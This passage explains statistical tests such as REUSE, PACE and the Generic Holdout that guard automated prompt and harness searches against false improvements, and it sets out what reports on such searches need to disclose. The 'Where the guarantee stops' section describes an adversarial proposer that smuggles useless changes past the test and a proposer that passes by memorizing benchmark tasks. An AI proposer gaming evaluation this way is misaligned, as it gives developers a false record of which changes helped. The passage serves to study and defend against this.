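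A run follows one path through the tree, and the tasks help determine which one, so REUSE's guarantee must cover every path. At round 10, with four candidates per round and two promotions so far, there are 36 ways to place the promotions and 16 ways to choose the promoted candidates. This gives 576 possible histories, each with four new comparisons, for a total of 2,304 comparisons.

With α = 0.05, this combination of round and promotion count gets 0.05 × 1/110 × 1/12, or about 0.00004. Dividing by 2,304 gives each comparison an allowance of about 1.6 in 100 million. The weights w_t sum to 1 across all rounds, and the weights v_p sum to 1 across all promotion counts, so the allowances in the whole tree sum to at most 5%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one promotion is false is at most 5%, however long the search runs.

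Rejections leak little information about the held-out data because a series of rejections can happen in only one way. Promotions leak more because each could have happened in any of many rounds and involved any of K candidates.

This strictness limits the improvements REUSE can detect. If a candidate and the current system have different results on a share d of tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

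√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n ).

With α = 0.05, K = 4 and d = 10%, that gives:

| Held-out tasks | Round 1 | Round 10, after two promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 8.0 points | 13.6 points |

The last figure is impossible to reach, because if the systems differ on only 10% of tasks, one can beat the other by at most 10 points. With 200 tasks, they would differ on about 20, and a candidate that won all 20 would still fail the test at round 10. At round 1, a candidate would need to win 17 of the 20 to pass.

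A developer can ease the limit by using development data to pick one candidate for each test, which sets K to 1. With 2,000 tasks, the smallest detectable gain at round 10 then falls from 4.3 to 3.8 points.

### Simpler rules for accepting changes

ZayxShawn's PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) also uses only the tasks on which the two systems disagree, but it treats the test as a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at each disagreement. Wealth grows by half after a win and falls by half after a loss. PACE accepts the candidate if wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss.

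If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, so average wealth never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, or 5%, no matter when the test stops. PACE can therefore accept a clearly better candidate early and skip the remaining evaluations. But at this bet size, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements, so a real improvement that wins 60% of them will usually fail the test.

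ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that revised their own prompts, using 40 development problems to decide which changes to keep and 120 others to audit those decisions. When the models sampled their answers at random and no large improvement was available, a loop that kept every apparent gain accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. Between 72% and 100% of the loop's changes showed no gain in the audit, though many may have been harmless because this count includes changes that had no effect. Keeping every apparent gain lowered the smallest model's score by 4.9 points, while the larger models lost less or showed no clear loss.

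In another test, ZayxShawn gave the models a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. PACE accepted only that repair. When the instruction was milder, removing it added about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points on average, while the greedy loop gained 18 but also accepted some false changes.

PACE limits the chance of wrongly accepting any one candidate, but it doesn't limit the chance of making at least one such error during a run. If 14 useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted about half the time. The 5% limit also assumes that the development tasks did not shape the candidate. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the proof does not cover adaptive reuse of those tasks across rounds and relies on experiments for that case.

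A Bonferroni rule limits the error for the whole run by dividing the total allowed error among the tests. With 1,600 tests and a 5% total, each test gets about 0.003%. ZayxShawn objects that the number of tests in an open-ended search isn't known in advance and that such strict limits reject real improvements. *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, addresses the first objection by using allowances with a finite total, like REUSE's weights. But its guarantee requires every test to be valid given what happened earlier, and reusing the same tasks can break that condition.

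### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues compared these rules on the task of predicting whether a patch of forest has one particular type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a program that trains a classifier. The researchers repeated the search with 30 random seeds. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether each promotion was a real improvement and to measure the final gains below. "PACE-style" here means an ordinary paired test at the 5% level, not PACE's betting procedure.

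| Rule | Reused examples | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 2,000 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| PACE-style | 2,000 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |
| Best-of-K | 10,000 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 |
| PACE-style | 10,000 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 |
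| REUSE | 10,000 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, Best-of-K, which promotes whichever candidate has the largest positive gain, made 75 false promotions, or 19% of all its promotions. These did little harm here. Best-of-K ended with the same improvement as REUSE, and measuring on reused examples inflated that improvement by only 0.4 points. The benefit of REUSE in this experiment was a trustworthy record of which changes had helped.

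REUSE also calculates a minimum total gain that the developer can report without a new test set. With 2,000 examples, comparing the final system directly with the starting one gave a guaranteed gain of 3.1 points on average, while the actual gain was 7.0. With 10,000 examples, the guaranteed gain rose to 5.3 points and the actual gain was 7.2. The guaranteed gain was below the measured gain in all 60 runs.

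REUSE and the Bonferroni-style rule were not compared under equal conditions. REUSE first screened changes on 20,000 development examples, and in follow-up runs with the same settings it consulted the reused examples only about four times per search. Its first test could therefore use a limit of 0.6%, 200 times looser than the Bonferroni-style limit. The rival proposers also saw scores on the reused examples, while REUSE's proposer saw only decisions. The results show that REUSE works as a whole, but much of its advantage may come from the screening.

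A variant that tested a candidate on the reused examples in every round supports this explanation. It made no false promotions, but it also promoted fewer changes per run than the main experiment: one instead of 3.2 with 2,000 examples, and 3.3 instead of 5.9 with 10,000.

Another experiment measured the effect of the test alone. The researchers weakened the screening so that more poor candidates got through, then ran REUSE with and without its test on 10,000 examples. With the test, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no real improvement and made 47 promotions, none false. Without it, REUSE made six false promotions in ten runs.

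### Where the guarantee stops

The evidence for REUSE comes from one classification dataset with thousands of examples, far more than most agent benchmarks have. Suppose a developer used REUSE on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, with one candidate per test. If the candidate and the current harness disagreed on 18 tasks, the candidate would have to win 15 of them to pass the first test, which would be a measured gain of 13 points. Most of the harness gains that researchers have reported on held-out data are smaller.

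Allocating the error budget better could help only to a limited extent. Sun and colleagues show that, for a broad class of threshold rules, an adversarial proposer that sees only yes-or-no decisions can still cause a false promotion if the threshold rises too slowly. Their attack resembles the vote among random guesses. The proposer combines each small but real improvement with a useless change, and sizes the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the useless change happens to raise its score on the held-out tasks. After enough promotions, the proposer puts all the useless changes that passed into one candidate, which appears much better but has no real advantage. A guarantee that covers every proposer has to allow for this attack, even though an ordinary proposer would not carry it out on purpose.

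The guarantee assumes that the held-out tasks are independent of the proposer, so it does not cover a proposer trained on the benchmark. Suppose such a proposer has memorized enough to fix 20 of the 200 held-out tasks without breaking any or improving anything else. The chance of 20 wins in 20 fair coin tosses is about one in a million, so the candidate passes easily even though it is no better on new tasks.

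The proposer's rule also applies to the people running the search. If a developer changes the proposer's instructions in response to scores on the reused tasks, the count of possible histories no longer includes every history that could occur.

### The Generic Holdout

Nakkiran and Błasiok proposed a simpler version of the same idea for scientific research. An analyst can explore one part of the data freely but may ask only whether a hypothesis passes a chosen test on the rest. The analyst gets a yes or no, never a score or a p-value, and stops after at most s questions or k confirmations. If each test has a false-positive chance of at most q, the chance of confirming any false hypothesis is at most

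s^k × q.

If only one confirmation is allowed, the bound is s × q, the same as a Bonferroni correction for a fixed list of questions. The analyst could have written that list in advance by assuming every answer would be no, because the process ends at the first yes. If more confirmations are allowed, the analyst can choose new questions after each yes, so the number of possible questions grows.

Suppose a developer plans up to 100 tests and wants a total error of 5%. If the search stops after the first confirmed improvement, each test needs an error limit of 0.05%. If the search may confirm three improvements, the formula requires a limit of 0.000005%. With 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, the smallest detectable gain is about 2.8 points in the first case and 4.1 in the second. The formula is somewhat stricter than necessary because it counts a million possible questions for three confirmations,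 while the exact count is 166,750.

REUSE counts the histories more precisely and does not need a fixed number of rounds. With one candidate per test, it could detect a gain of about 2.3 points at the first test, but would require 4.9 points at the hundredth test after two promotions. The Generic Holdout, set for three confirmations, requires 4.1 points at every test. REUSE suits a search that may find its improvements early, while the Generic Holdout suits a developer who expects most ideas to fail and wants to find only a few that work.

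Developers can also use the Generic Holdout to test questions other than whether one system beats another, such as whether a verifier accepts fewer than 10% of wrong answers or whether a selector beats majority vote, as long as a valid test exists for the question. These questions must all count towards the same limits if they use the same tasks. A developer who wants to publish the size of an improvement still needs another set of tasks to measure it.

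### What a report must disclose

Readers cannot tell from a score alone whether the test tasks influenced the system, so they also need the history of its tuning. Suppose two reports each describe an increase from 60% to 70% on 200 tasks. In the first, the developers froze a single system and ran it once. If the old and new results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain is probably real. In the second, the developers picked the best of 240 configurations on the same 200 tasks, and luck alone could account for almost all of the 10 points.

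Hariri and colleagues say developers should report the prompt, the full sampling settings and their order, the source of each verifier score, the rules for ties and invalid answers, and the stopping conditions. Developers should also count all computation, including discarded attempts and verifier calls, and specify which kinds of variation their error bars cover. Resampling the questions, for instance, does not show how much the score would change if the model answered them again. Hariri and colleagues also require developers to set calibration values and other tunable numbers using held-out data, never test labels.

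A full description of the finished system still leaves out how the developers arrived at it. To judge leakage, readers also need the following:

| What to disclose | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Every use of each labelled set, including calibration | Which reported scores are leaked |
| Whether tasks in different sets share repositories, documents or templates | Whether the test tasks are really separate |
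| The number of configurations tried and the feedback from each test | How large the optimism gap could be |
| The date of the freeze and every test run after it | Whether the developers retried after a poor result |
| The origin of the starting harness and any search archives | Whether the system inherited earlier tuning |
| The dates of the test tasks and of each model's training data, including the proposer's | Whether a model could have memorized the tasks |
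| Task-by-task results for the tuned and starting systems | How much of the difference could be chance |

Task-by-task results are especially useful because readers can run a sign test on them. If the report also includes these results for the rejected configurations, readers can estimate how much of the winning configuration's lead is real.

Developers can leave failed attempts out of such a report, and the finished system would look the same. A log kept by someone outside the project is harder for them to edit and would show repeat test runs they had not mentioned. It would not record tests they ran on their own copy of a public benchmark, so the strongest evidence still comes from tasks they have never had access to.
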